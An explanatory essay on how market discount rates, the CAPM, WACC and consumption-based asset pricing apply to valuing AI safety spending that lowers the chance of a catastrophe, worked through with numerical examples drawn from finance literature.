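# Market discount rates and the value of AI safety investments that avert catastrophe

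## How finance sets a discount rate

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which an analyst scales a future amount down to its value today. Companies use one to compare money spent now with money expected later, and they usually derive it from financial markets. The standard tool is the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), a formula from the 1960s that relates an asset's return to its risk. Companies use the result to calculate a weighted average cost of capital (WACC), the average return their lenders and shareholders require. Governments also discount public projects, often at lower rates, which they derive from assumptions about economic growth and people's impatience.

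These methods are hard to apply to spending on AI safety, because its main benefit is avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose the board of an AI company is considering a programme that costs $50 million this year and has an expected benefit of $100 million ten years from now. The finance officer proposes to discount the benefit at the usual 9 percent. The programme fails at that rate but would pass at 5 percent. A foundation or a ministry might get the same advice from its own finance staff.

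An AI safety investment is money spent or revenue given up now to make a catastrophe caused by AI less likely or less severe. Examples include research into controlling advanced models, tests before a release, protection of a model against theft, and a postponed launch, where the cost is lost sales. A content filter that a company installs to please customers counts only to the extent that it reduces the probability or severity of a catastrophe. A company pays for these investments with its shareholders' money, a foundation with an endowment that could support other causes, and a ministry with taxes or borrowing. The benefit is the averted loss, which is the expected loss without the investment minus the expected loss with it. For example, if a programme lowers the probability of a $10 billion loss in year ten from 3 percent to 2 percent, the averted loss is 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100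 million.

### Present value and opportunity cost

The present value of a future amount is that amount divided by (1 + discount rate) once for every year of waiting. For the programme's benefit:

- at 9 percent, $100 million ÷ 1.09¹⁰ = $42.2 million today;
- at 5 percent, $100 million ÷ 1.05¹⁰ = $61.4 million today.

Subtracting the $50 million cost gives a net present value of −$7.8 million at 9 percent and $11.4 million at 5 percent. The investment breaks even at a rate of about 7.2 percent. A longer wait increases the proportional difference between the benefit's present values at the two rates. If the benefit came after thirty years, it would be worth $7.5 million today at 9 percent and three times as much at 5 percent.

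Investors discount future benefits because their money has other uses. If the board could put $50 million into investments that earn 9 percent a year, it would have $118 million after ten years, more than the programme's expected benefit. In his lectures *The Cost of Capital*, Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, stresses that a discount rate of this kind is an opportunity cost, not a funding cost. It measures what the investor could earn elsewhere in the market on investments of equivalent risk, regardless of where the money came from or what the lender charged for it.

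The words "of equivalent risk" matter because a safe project should not be compared with a portfolio of shares. Shares earn more than government bonds on average because their owners put up with bad years. For the same reason, Damodaran says the rate should reflect the risk of the investment, not of whoever makes it. Damodaran (2026), in *Cost of Equity and Capital (US)*, estimates the average cost of capital at 4.36 percent for general utilities and 10.55 percent for semiconductor companies. If each company used its own rate for the same safety programme, the utility would value the averted loss at $65 million and the chipmaker at $37 million.

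Setting a discount rate by the project's risk can raise the rate as well as lower it. A ministry can borrow cheaply because taxpayers stand behind its debt. That does not make a risky project safe, so it is no reason to discount the project at the government's borrowing rate.

### Which risks earn a return

Investors do not earn a higher return for risk they can remove by diversifying. Suppose a project pays $20 million or nothing with equal chances. An investor who owns all of it can expect $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million. If the investor instead holds one-hundredth of each of a hundred such projects, and their successes are unrelated, the average stays the same but the standard deviation falls to $1 million. If the projects offered extra return for the risk removed this way, investors with many holdings would bid up their prices until the extra return vanished.

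Diversification fails against whatever hits all the projects at once, such as a recession. What matters for the required return is how much a project adds to that shared risk, and the CAPM measures it with beta: the covariance of the asset's return with the return on the whole market, divided by the variance of the market's return. The market as a whole has a beta of 1, and an asset whose payoff is certain has a beta of 0. An asset that pays most when the market does badly has a negative beta. The formula is

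required return = safe rate + beta × (expected market return − safe rate).

Welch's chapter *The Capital Asset Pricing Model*, from a corporate finance textbook, gives an example with a safe rate of 3 percent and an expected market return of 8 percent, a difference of 5 points. A project with a beta of 0.5 must have an expected return of 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 percent, and one with a beta of 2 must have an expected return of 13 percent. If the riskier project's expected return is below 13 percent, the managers should turn it down and return the money to shareholders, who have better uses for it. The same arithmetic with a beta of −1 gives 3 − 5 = −2 percent. Investors would accept an expected loss on such an asset because it offsets some of the risk in the rest of their portfolio.

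The inputs change over time, and the extra return on the market is hard to estimate. Kroll (2026), a valuation firm, recommended a premium of 5.0 percentage points for the United States in January 2026. The ten-year US Treasury bond yielded 4.94 percent on 30 October (EconoTimes, *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October*, 2026). With these inputs, the required return on shares in a software company with a beta of 1.28 is 11.3 percent. But Damodaran finds that historical averages would have supported a market premium anywhere from 5.5 to 14.5 points at the start of 2026, depending on the period, the kind of average and the choice of safe asset. Going from the lowest to the highest of those premiums raises the same company's required return by more than 11 points.

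In Damodaran's scheme, the risk that a project will not work belongs in its expected payoff. Safety research often fails, so a board may feel that 9 percent is too low, but raising the discount rate for this reason is a common mistake that counts the failures twice. If a programme has a one in ten chance of working and would avert an expected $1 billion in losses if it does, the expected benefit is $100 million, which already accounts for the chance of failure. The exception is an owner who cannot diversify, such as a founder whose whole fortune is in one company. That owner bears all of the company's risk and can reasonably require a higher return.

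### Where the usual 9 percent comes from

A company raises money from shareholders and from lenders, and its WACC averages what each group requires:

WACC = share of equity × cost of equity + share of debt × cost of debt after tax.

The cost of equity usually comes from the CAPM. The cost of debt is the interest rate lenders charge, less the tax the company saves by deducting interest. For 309 US software companies in January 2026, Damodaran puts the cost of equity at 9.64 percent and the cost of debt after tax at 3.97 percent. Shareholders supply 94.72 percent of the capital and lenders 5.28 percent. The WACC is therefore 0.9472 × 9.64 + 0.0528 × 3.97 = 9.34 percent, close to the finance officer's figure. With the late-2026 inputs above, it would be about 11 percent.

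The safe rate accounts for roughly 4 points of that 9.34 percent. Most of the rest compensates investors for the fact that software shares tend to fall when the market falls, and to fall further than the average share. Anyone who applies the rate to a safety programme therefore implicitly assumes that averted losses rise and fall with the economy as software profits do.

Separating the discount for risk from the discount for time shows how large this assumption is. Damodaran does this with the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that an investor would accept in place of a risky one. With a safe rate of 3 percent and a required return of 9 percent, an expected $100 million in year two is worth as much as a guaranteed $89.3 million that year. The discount for risk also compounds, so the guaranteed equivalent of an expected $100 million falls to $57 million in year ten and $18 million in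 year thirty. A constant 9 percent rate is right only for a payoff whose risk accumulates at that pace every year.

A hurdle rate is the minimum expected return an organisation requires before it approves a project. Managers choose the hurdle rate, whereas the WACC is an estimate of what investors could earn elsewhere. They may set the hurdle equal to the WACC, or higher because they distrust optimistic forecasts or have too few staff for every worthwhile project. Damodaran criticises hurdles that only reflect what managers would like to earn, and warns that using one hurdle for a whole company makes its safe businesses subsidise its risky ones. The programme before the board earns 7.2 percent a year, so it fails a hurdle of 9 percent and would fall far short of one of 15 percent.

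Adjusting for inflation alone can change whether the programme passes. Market rates like the 9 percent are nominal, meaning they include compensation for rising prices. Analysts often state future losses in today's prices, and they need to discount those amounts at a real rate, which excludes inflation. *Data Update 5 for 2026* (Damodaran, 2026) cites a US inflation forecast of 2.24 percent, which reduces a nominal 9 percent to a real rate of about 6.6 percent. If the $100 million is in today's prices, its present value is $52.7 million instead of $42.2 million, and the programme passes.

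Damodaran also thinks that analysts spend too long refining the discount rate, which in his view is not the most critical input to a valuation. At the start of 2026, four-fifths of US companies had a cost of capital between 5.26 and 9.88 percent. Across that range, the value of the averted loss falls from $60 million to $39 million. His view is partly right here, because a board that believed the programme cut the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points instead of one would double its estimate of that value. But the programme costs $50 million, which lies between the two values, so the rate still determines whether it is worth more than it costs.

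### The general rule beneath the CAPM

The CAPM is a special case of a rule that Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, a chapter of a standard textbook on asset pricing, derives from a single choice. An investor wonders whether to buy a little more of some asset. Paying for it means consuming less today. Later the payoff allows the investor to consume more, and how much that extra consumption is worth depends on how rich or poor the investor is by then. The investor goes on buying until the satisfaction lost today equals the satisfaction expected later. Rearranged, this condition becomes

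price = E[m × x],

where x is the payoff and E is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The remaining term, m, is the stochastic discount factor: the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state, per unit of that state's probability. Under the usual assumption about how satisfaction rises with consumption,

m = (consumption now ÷ consumption then)^γ ÷ (1 + δ).

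Here δ is the yearly rate of impatience. The exponent γ is relative risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. With γ = 2, someone whose consumption has halved values an extra dollar four times as much as before.

A hypothetical economy illustrates the rule. Next year, consumption has a 90 percent chance of rising by 3 percent and a 10 percent chance of falling by 20 percent. If γ is 2 and δ is 1 percent, m is 0.93 in the rich state and 1.55 in the poor one. Each of the four assets below has an expected payoff of $10.

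| Asset | Payoff | Price today | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bond | $10 in either state | $9.95 | 0.5% |
| Coin toss | $20 or nothing, whatever the state | $9.95 | 0.5% |
| Boom asset | $11.11 in the rich state only | $9.33 | 7.2% |
| Insurance | $100 in the poor state only | $15.47 | −35% |

The coin toss costs the same as the bond, despite being far more volatile, because its outcome is unrelated to whether people are rich or poor. The boom asset is cheap because it pays when an extra dollar matters least. Buyers of the insurance willingly pay 50 percent more than its expected payoff, just as Cochrane says homeowners expect to lose money on fire insurance and are happy to hold it. An analyst who discounted all four at 9 percent would value each at $9.17, which is nearly right for the boom asset but about 40 percent too low for the insurance. A high price for a given payoff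 means a low required return, so a payoff that arrives when people are poor calls for a low discount rate, possibly a negative one. The row that fits an averted AI catastrophe depends on how rich people would be in the futures where safety work averts the catastrophe.

The CAPM follows if investors feel poor exactly when the market is down, so that the market's return can stand in for m. A version closer to the general rule uses consumption beta, which is calculated like ordinary beta but with total consumption in the economy in place of the market. The required return is then approximately the safe rate plus consumption beta × γ × the variance of consumption growth.

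The consumption version does a poor job of explaining actual share prices, a problem economists call the equity premium puzzle. Over the fifty years of American data that Cochrane uses, shares returned about 9 percent a year after inflation and Treasury bills about 1 percent, while consumption growth had a standard deviation of only about 1 percent. Explaining that gap would require a γ of about 50, but most economists regard values in the low single digits as plausible. The logic of pricing by state still holds, because it does not depend on any one formula for m. But a discount rate computed from ordinary consumption data and a modest γ relies on a method that would not have come close to predicting the return on shares.

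### The safe rate and the Ramsey relation

Applied to a payoff that is the same in every state, the rule gives the safe rate. If consumption grows steadily at a rate g, the safe rate is approximately δ + γ × g. Impatient people want a reward for waiting. People who expect to be richer later also want one, because an extra dollar will mean less to them by then. Now add a hazard rate, the yearly probability that a catastrophe strikes, given that it has not struck yet. If the catastrophe would leave nobody to enjoy the benefit, the chance that the benefit ever reaches anyone shrinks each year by the hazard rate, and the discount rate rises by the same amount:

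safe rate = impatience + hazard rate + γ × growth.

Economists call the formula without the hazard rate the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, but the version with the hazard rate is the one that matters for catastrophes. The British government has used a formula similar to that version for decades. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets impatience at 0.5 percent, catastrophic risk at 1 percent, γ at 1 and growth at 2 percent, which give a real rate of 3.5 percent. The 1 percent for catastrophic risk also includes a small premium for the tendency of public benefits to rise and fall with incomes, so it is not a pure hazard rate.

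In June 2026 Freeman and Groom (2026), two economists the Treasury had commissioned to review the rate, revisited the formula in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. They kept impatience at 0.5 percent, raised γ to 1.25, lowered growth to 1.5 percent and subtracted half a percentage point for rare disasters, which gave 1.875 percent. Inflation-protected government bonds yielded slightly over 2 percent at the time, and the economists settled on a safe rate of 2 percent, plus 1 point for the risk of an average public project. The government cut its headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent in the November Budget, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

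Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point from the discount rate, whereas the hazard rate is added to it, and both adjustments are sound. The hazard rate is added because a catastrophe that leaves no one to benefit makes saving for the future less worthwhile. The half point is subtracted because a catastrophe that leaves survivors much poorer makes saving more worthwhile, as they will need the money badly. For projects that pay off mainly in such bad times, such as pandemic preparedness, Freeman and Groom recommend a rate of only 1.5 percent. At that rate, $100 million in ten years, in today's prices, is worth $86 million now, compared with $74 million at 3 percent and $53 million at the real equivalent of a nominal 9 percent. Because a safety programme exists to lower the hazard rate, analysts cannot treat that rate as fixed when they value the programme.

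### What the CAPM assumes

Welch teaches the CAPM because companies use it, but says it has predicted which stocks earn high or low returns so badly that finance researchers no longer believe in it for that purpose. This reduces confidence equally in a discount rate of 9 percent and in a rate of −2 percent for a project with a negative beta. The case for opportunity cost is stronger, because an investor can buy a broad stock fund whatever explains its returns.

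The CAPM also rests on assumptions that matter more for catastrophes than for ordinary investments. It applies to assets that investors can buy and sell freely, and it treats the market portfolio as everything they own. Cochrane notes that it depends heavily on investors having no income from outside their assets, an assumption the general rule does not need. Most people, however, live mainly on wages. A catastrophe that destroyed jobs or health could leave them desperate in ways that share prices would only partly reflect, and no one trades claims on most of what they would lose.

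The model also measures risk by a single number, the variance. An even chance of winning or losing $10 has an average payoff of zero and a standard deviation of $10. So does a gamble with a 99 percent chance of gaining about $1 and a 1 percent chance of losing $99.50. Someone who owns only $100 would lose at most a tenth of it on the first bet, but has a 1 percent chance of losing nearly all of it on the second. Variance is an adequate summary when returns follow a bell curve or when investors care only about average and variance, but neither condition holds for rare, very large losses.

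Finally, the project has to be small. Buying a little of an asset changes the riskiness of a person's consumption only through the asset's covariance with everything else the person has, which is why beta is enough. Buying a lot of it also changes how rich the person is in each state, which changes the stochastic discount factor itself. The programme before the board is small in this sense, since a $10 billion loss is minor next to a national economy. A programme that might save a fifth of national output is not small, even if it changes the probability of disaster by only one in a million. The price of the first rescued dollar is based on how poor people would be without the programme, and the rescue would make them less poor. For public projects that could change the growth rate of the economy, Freeman and Groom would have analysts calculate the effect on people's welfare directly instead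 of using the standard discount rates.

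## What an averted catastrophe pays, and in which futures

To value a safety programme, an analyst needs two probability distributions of future losses, one with the programme and one without it. The payoff is the difference between them. The programme before the board, for example, lowers the probability of a $10 billion loss in year ten from 3 to 2 percent.

In 97 of a hundred equally likely futures, no catastrophe happens, whether or not the company spends the money. In two, a catastrophe happens despite the programme. The whole expected benefit of $100 million comes from the remaining one, in which the programme prevents the loss. If the programme also reduced the loss to $6 billion in the two catastrophes it failed to prevent, it would pay off in three futures instead of one, and the expected loss would fall from $300 million to $120 million, a benefit of $180 million.

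### A benefit that nobody observes

A finance officer might object that averting a catastrophe produces no cash flow. No customer pays the company for preventing one, and in year ten its accounts will look the same in the future where it averted a catastrophe as in the 97 futures where there was nothing to prevent.

But every investment decision rests on expectations. A landlord considering fire doors estimates how often fires start and how much they would destroy with and without the doors. Those estimates are enough to decide whether the doors are worth their price, even if the building never catches fire.

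Investors also price in losses that have not happened yet. Johnstone (2025), in *Regulated Rate of Return*, compares two identical factories, one of which stands on an earthquake fault. That factory is worth less from the start, even in years without an earthquake. In a numerical example, Johnstone values a firm with an expected payoff of $100 in a year's time at $86.73. The firm then learns of a lawsuit that it has a 50 percent chance of losing, at a cost of $100, and its value falls at once to $39.85. Lowering the chance of defeat from 50 to 40 percent would immediately be worth about $9.40 to the owners, whatever the court later decided.

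The company does lose the ability to check afterwards whether the money did any good. Suppose the directors think the programme is equally likely to work as planned or to do nothing. After ten years without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule raises their confidence that it worked from 50 percent to 50.3 percent. A catastrophe would lower it only to 40 percent. Fire doors are easier to judge, because manufacturers can test them in a furnace and insurers can compare thousands of fires. An AI company can test parts of a programme, for example by staging an attempt to steal a model, but it has no record of past catastrophes to learn from.

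The valuation therefore depends on an estimate of how much the programme lowers the probability of catastrophe. Later results will almost never correct this estimate, and people who want the programme approved have room to exaggerate it. A board that suspects exaggeration should lower the estimate. Raising the discount rate instead would reduce the value of distant benefits more than near ones, even though the exaggeration has nothing to do with when the benefits arrive.

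### Insurance and self-protection

Most safety spending works differently from the market insurance it is often compared to. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes three ways to deal with a possible loss. Market insurance pays people money after the loss in exchange for a premium, self-insurance makes the loss smaller, and self-protection makes it less likely. *Prevention and precaution* (Courbage, Rey and Treich) gives sprinklers as an example of self-insurance and stronger door locks as an example of self-protection. Good brakes on a car do both, since they prevent some accidents and make others less severe.

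Most AI safety work is self-protection. Pre-release tests, protection against model theft and research into controlling models all aim to make a catastrophe less likely. Emergency shutdown procedures and backups of essential services are closer to self-insurance. So is extra intensive-care capacity for a pandemic, which Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2023) use as an example of a public project whose benefits come in bad times. They contrast it with extra railway capacity, which is most useful in a boom.

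Market insurance cannot protect a whole society from a catastrophe that hits everyone, because a policy only moves the loss from its holder to the insurer and leaves the country just as poor. Insurance can still affect spending on prevention. Ehrlich and Becker found that access to it can lead people to spend more on self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, depending on how likely the loss is to begin with. Self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, is a substitute for market insurance, so people do more of it when insurance becomes expensive.

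The value of a benefit depends on whether it comes from insurance or self-protection. Insurance takes money from people in good futures and gives it to them in bad ones. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) quotes Ehrlich and Becker's remark that self-protection "does not redistribute income". It costs the same in every future and leaves the size of the loss unchanged. A programme of this kind never pays people who have just lived through a catastrophe. When it works, the catastrophe does not happen and people are as rich as usual. Valuing its benefit at the price of a dollar after a catastrophe would therefore overstate it, while using the price of a dollar in a normal year would understate it.

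### What people would pay to avert a halving of consumption

Suppose consumption at some future date is normally 100, but there is a 2 percent probability of a catastrophe that halves it. Relative risk aversion, γ, is 3. An extra unit of consumption is then worth (100 ÷ consumption)³ times as much as it is in a normal year, which is 2³ = 8 times as much when consumption is 50. A small insurance policy that pays one unit after the catastrophe is therefore worth eight times as much as a claim that pays one unit in normal times with the same probability.

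Averting the catastrophe restores 50 units of consumption, each worth less than the one before. The first unit raises consumption from 50 to 51, when people need it badly, and is worth about 8. The last raises it from 99 to 100 and is worth barely more than 1. The table adds up the value of all 50 units in steps of ten.

| Rise in consumption | Value in normal-year units | Average value per unit |
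|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | 61 | 6.1 |
| 60 to 70 | 37 | 3.7 |
| 70 to 80 | 24 | 2.4 |
| 80 to 90 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 90 to 100 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 50 to 100 | 150 | 3.0 |

The total is the integral of (100 ÷ c)³ as consumption, c, goes from 50 to 100. Averting the fall is worth 150 for a money loss of 50, or three times as much. A programme that lowers the probability by one percentage point averts an expected money loss of 0.5 and produces a benefit of 1.5. For other values of γ and other sizes of loss, the ratio is

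(s^(1−γ) − 1) ÷ ((γ − 1) × (1 − s)),

where s is the share of consumption that survives the catastrophe. With s = 0.5 and γ = 3, this is (4 − 1) ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 3.

The figure of 150 is in units of normal-year consumption, but the money for the programme could have bought a safe bond, which pays in every future, including the catastrophic one. A sure unit is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 8 = 1.14 normal-year units on average, because it gives some protection against disaster. The same effect explains low interest rates in models of economies exposed to rare disasters. Measured in sure units, averting the fall is worth 150 ÷ 1.14, or about 132. Dividing by the money loss of 50 gives a risk multiplier of 2.6. The risk multiplier is what society would pay to avert a risk, divided by the expected money loss, before any discounting for time.

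The multiplier is large only when the loss is large relative to total consumption. With the same γ and probability, it would be 1.2 for a catastrophe that reduced consumption by a tenth. If the people of a country that consumes $20 trillion a year shared a $10 billion loss equally, the multiplier would be about 1.001, and they would pay almost exactly the expected loss in dollars to avert it. The formula can't be used for extinction, which leaves no consumption.

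### Why more risk aversion can mean less prevention

Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* that more risk-averse people spend more on self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but not always on self-protection, which reduces its probability. In futures where self-protection fails, the buyer bears both the loss and the cost of trying to prevent it, so the worst outcome is worse than it would have been without the spending.

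In Peter's example, someone has a wealth of 200 and a 65 percent chance of losing 100. Spending 30 would reduce that chance to 35 percent. Expected wealth (135) and variance are the same either way, but the spending lowers the worst outcome from 100 to 70. A person with any constant, positive γ would refuse to pay.

The halving example has the same limit. With γ at 2, 3 and 5, the multiplier is 1.9, 2.6 and 4.6. It peaks at about 6 when γ is between 7 and 8, then falls back to 1.0 at a γ of 50, the value that Cochrane's data on shares would require. A society that risk-averse cares almost only about how much it would have left in a catastrophe. Lowering the probability from 2 to 1 percent leaves half the danger in place, and paying for the programme leaves society with less money if the catastrophe happens.

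A high probability of catastrophe also lowers the multiplier. With γ at 3, it falls from 2.6 when the probability is 2 percent to 1.8 when it is 10 percent, and drops below 1 at about 29 percent. Above that, people would pay less for a small reduction in the probability than the expected monetary loss it prevents, because they would rather keep the money in reserve. This matters for anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, but it assumes that savings survive the catastrophe. If the catastrophe made safe bonds worthless, people who had spent their savings on prevention would be no worse off in it, and the multiplier would be at least 3.

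At a probability of 2 percent, more risk aversion justifies more prevention across the range of γ that most economists find plausible. This fits a 1999 result, which Peter credits to Jullien and colleagues, that greater risk aversion raises self-protection if and only if the probability of loss is below a threshold. The threshold depends on people's preferences, so it is hard to test against data.

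Timing also matters, because a company pays for safety work years before the danger it addresses. Courbage and colleagues describe a model by Menegatti in which people pay for protection in a safe period before the possible loss. If the chance of loss is one half, people who save more when the future is uncertain buy more protection in this model than people who are indifferent to risk. When the payment and the possible loss fall in the same period, they buy less than people who are indifferent to risk.

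Self-insurance has a similar weakness if it might not work. A company can fully test an emergency shutdown procedure only in a real emergency, and it may pay for the procedure and still suffer the damage. Courbage and colleagues report that when self-insurance might fail, greater risk aversion no longer always increases spending on it either.

### The discount rates this implies

An analyst could try to express the multiplier of 2.6 as a discount rate. If the safe rate is 1 percent after inflation, the constant yearly rate that gives the right present value satisfies

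1 + implied rate = 1.01 ÷ 2.6^(1 ÷ years of waiting).

The table applies this to an expected money loss of 1 at different dates. The last column shows the error from applying the rate that is correct at ten years to every date.

| Years until the risk | Implied rate | Correct value today | Value at the ten-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −62% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | −8% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 | −2% | 2.0 | 13.5 |
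| 100 | 0% | 1.0 | 5,900 |

The severity of the catastrophe and people's aversion to it are the same in every row. The implied rate changes because the multiplier applies once, however long the wait, while a discount rate compounds every year. A negative rate that gives the right value for one date therefore gives absurd values for others. The risk adjustment should go in the payoff, leaving the discount rate to account only for the wait.

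A certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that people value as much as a risky payoff. It is below the expected payoff for an ordinary project, but above it for protection against a catastrophe. If a programme lowers the probability of the halving by one percentage point, it averts an expected loss of 0.5 units, but people value that as much as a guaranteed 1.32. Discounted at 1 percent for ten years, the guaranteed amount is worth 1.19 today. An analyst who discounted the expected 0.5 at 6.6 percent, the real equivalent of the finance officer's 9 percent, would get 0.26. The correct value is 4.5 times as high, because using the certainty equivalent raises it by a factor of 2.6 and using the lower rate raises it by a factor of 1.7.

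Raising the discount rate for a risky loss can make a project look better because of the added risk. *Evaluating Negative Benefits* (Beedles, 1978) describes a project that costs $5,000 now, brings in $11,500 after a year and has an expected loss of $6,600 in the second year. At 9 percent, its net present value is −$4.63. Beedles then makes the final loss more uncertain while keeping its average at $6,600, and raises the rate to 11 percent to reflect the extra risk. The net present value becomes +$3.65, so the project now looks worth doing, because the higher rate makes the future loss look smaller. The harm from a possible AI catastrophe would also look smaller if a board discounted it at a higher rate because AI is a risky business.

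In practice, economists often prefer modest adjustments to the rate. Gollier and colleagues surveyed 948 economists, and three-quarters thought discount rates should depend on a project's risk. The average recommended rate ranged from 2.28 percent for climate mitigation to 3.38 percent for railways, a difference that changes a present value by about 11 percent over ten years. *Accounting for Systematic Risk in Benefit-Cost Analysis* proposes a simpler rule, which adds 1 percentage point to the rate for benefits that rise with consumption per person and subtracts 1 point for those that move the other way. The paper calls the rule ad hoc but better than no adjustment. It may be adequate for projects whose benefits vary mildly with the economy. In the halving example, though, a rate 1 point lower would take about 97 years to raise the present value by a factor of 2.6.

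The US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in *Circular No. A-94* (2023) to convert the uncertain benefits of public spending into certainty equivalents where they could. Agencies that did so used a real discount rate of 2.0 percent under the Office's *Circular No. A-94 Appendix D* (2023). The default for other agencies was 3.1 percent, but the Office allowed that spending on pandemic preparedness might justify a negative risk premium. The Office's director revoked this guidance in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) and restored the 1992 version, under which agencies start from a real rate of 7 percent but may still estimate certainty equivalents in some cases.

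### Why the CAPM has no standard rate for safety work

The CAPM can also produce certainty equivalents. McGraw Hill's *A Certainty-Equivalent Version of the CAPM*, a supplement to a finance textbook, rearranges the usual formula into

price = (expected payoff − λ × covariance) ÷ (1 + safe rate).

The covariance is between the payoff, in money, and the market's return. The factor λ is the market's extra return over the safe rate, divided by the variance of the market's return. If a payoff tends to arrive when the market is down, its covariance is negative and the deduction becomes an addition. The required return follows from the price:

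1 + required return = (1 + safe rate) ÷ (1 − λ × covariance ÷ expected payoff).

The required return therefore depends on the ratio of the covariance to the expected payoff. If only one of them changes, the correct discount rate changes too. *Sensitivity of the Discount Rate to the Expected Payoff in Project Valuation* expresses this as a present-value formula in which the discount rate in the denominator depends on the expected payoff in the numerator.

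Johnstone's lawsuit example shows how large the effect can be. Expected damages of $50 halve the firm's expected payoff from $100 to $50, but the outcome of the case is unrelated to the economy, so the payoff's covariance with the market doesn't change. The required return therefore rises from 15.3 to 25.5 percent. Johnstone criticises textbooks that tell analysts to lower the expected payoff for such a risk and keep the old rate, which here would overvalue the firm by 9 percent. Valuing the two cash flows separately avoids this error. The original business is worth $86.73, the expected damages are worth $46.87 at the safe rate, and the difference is the correct price, apart from rounding.

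Unrelated benefits would change the rate for a safety programme in the same way. If the risk is a year away, the programme that lowers the probability of the halving by one percentage point has an expected payoff of 0.5, a certainty equivalent of 1.32 and an implied rate of −62 percent. Suppose the programme also prevents routine outages, with an expected benefit of another 0.5 unconnected with the wider economy. The expected payoff rises to 1.0, the certainty equivalent to 1.82 and the implied rate to −44 percent, although nothing about the catastrophe has changed. A company therefore could not safely use the rate for one safety programme to value another.

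Lintner, one of the economists who developed the CAPM, warned in 1965 against looking for a ready-made discount rate of this kind. In a passage that Johnstone quotes, Lintner explains that analysts derive the rate from the price, and that doing so requires everything needed to calculate the price directly.

Johnstone takes the argument further and cites as support a survey in which 65.4 percent of managers said that risks specific to their firm affect its discount rate. The survey is weak evidence, because managers who count the same risk twice would give the same answer. Johnstone also explains an important exception. If a chance event unrelated to the economy reduces the whole payoff by some proportion, the expected payoff and the covariance shrink by the same proportion, so the rate doesn't change. This applies to research that may fail, so Damodaran is right that the chance of failure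 belongs in the expected payoff and not in the discount rate.

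## Using one discount rate for every project

*The WACC Fallacy* (Krüger, Landier and Thesmar, 2015) cites surveys in which most firms report using a single discount rate for every project. The paper calls this practice the WACC fallacy because a company's WACC is the right rate only for projects about as risky as the company itself.

*Capital Budgeting Applications and Pitfalls*, another chapter of Welch's textbook, gives an example. A company with a 5 percent cost of capital considers buying a riskier business for $10 million. The business has an expected payoff of $11 million in one year, and investors require a 15 percent return from businesses like it. The purchase loses $430,000 when discounted at 15 percent, but appears to gain $480,000 at the buyer's own 5 percent.

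Using one discount rate for every project also makes safe projects look worse than they are. Suppose the losses that the AI company's $50 million programme averts are unrelated to the state of the economy. The programme's beta is then 0, so the right discount rate is the risk-free rate. The programme has a net present value of $11.7 million at the ten-year Treasury yield of 4.94 percent, but it appears to lose $7.8 million at the company's usual 9 percent.

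A company that discounts everything at 9 percent turns down safe projects that return 7 percent and accepts very risky ones that return 11 percent. These mistakes can reinforce each other. As the business becomes riskier, shareholders require a higher return, which raises the company's WACC and rules out still more safe projects.

### Evidence from divisions and acquisitions

Companies rarely publish the rates they apply to individual divisions, so Krüger and colleagues looked for signs of the fallacy in how much divisions invest. They studied companies that operated in more than one industry between 1987 and 2007, about 750 a year. On average, a company's largest division brought in 73 percent of its sales. They estimated each smaller division's beta from the shares of companies in its industry, then subtracted the beta of the largest division's industry.

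If managers discount every project at the main business's rate, they will invest too much in divisions riskier than the main business and too little in safer ones. The data fit this pattern. When a division's beta was 0.35 higher relative to the main business's, its yearly investment rate was about 0.6 percentage points higher, or roughly a tenth of the average rate. If managers had used each division's own rate, the main business's beta should have made no difference to what the smaller divisions invested.

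Business ties between divisions do not seem to explain the result. A toy company that also runs lorries will buy more lorries whenever it makes more toys, so the toy business's cost of capital would affect both, even if the company used a different discount rate for each. But the estimate did not change when the researchers controlled for the main division's investment, and it was no larger for divisions that trade heavily with each other. The researchers also controlled for growth opportunities, size and cash flow. The evidence is still indirect, because they never saw the discount rates themselves.

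The distortion was smaller where a mistake would cost more, as in divisions nearly as large as the main business and in companies whose divisions differed widely in risk. It was also smaller where the chief executive owned more than 1 percent of the company. A safety team is usually a small part of an AI company, so the company's managers would have little reason to work out a separate rate for it. The link between beta and investment was statistically significant only for divisions safer than the main business, although the estimate for riskier divisions was similar.

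Krüger and colleagues measured the cost of the fallacy in 6,366 acquisitions in which an American company bought a business in a different industry. A buyer that is less risky than its target, and applies its own low rate, will overvalue the target. Over the seven days around the announcement, buyers with a lower beta than their target lost about 0.8 percent of their own stock market value relative to other buyers. That is about $16 million a deal, or 8 percent of the value of the average target. The abstract of the published version gives 0.7 percent instead of 0.8.

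This estimate assumes that investors judge acquisitions correctly on average. It also covers only the cost of overpaying for risky businesses. The method can't measure the mistake that matters most for a safety programme, turning down good safe projects, because there is no announcement for investors to react to.

The CAPM predicts share returns badly, but Krüger and colleagues argue that a beta can still be a reasonable measure of a project's underlying economic risk. Their results support this, because if betas contained no such information, investors would have had no reason to react worse to deals in which the buyer had the lower beta.

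### Hurdle rates above the cost of capital

Many companies also set their single rate well above their WACC. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected these rates from conference calls in which managers discuss results with analysts. They and a team of assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from calls between 2002 and 2021 and found rates for about 2,500 large firms in 20 countries.

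Gormsen and Huber's research summary, *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), puts firms' average discount rate 3 percentage points above their cost of capital. In the United States the gap grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 points in 2020, partly because the cost of capital fell and managers didn't adjust their discount rates. When a firm's estimate of its cost of capital changed by 1 point, its discount rate moved by only about 0.25 points over the next three to four years.

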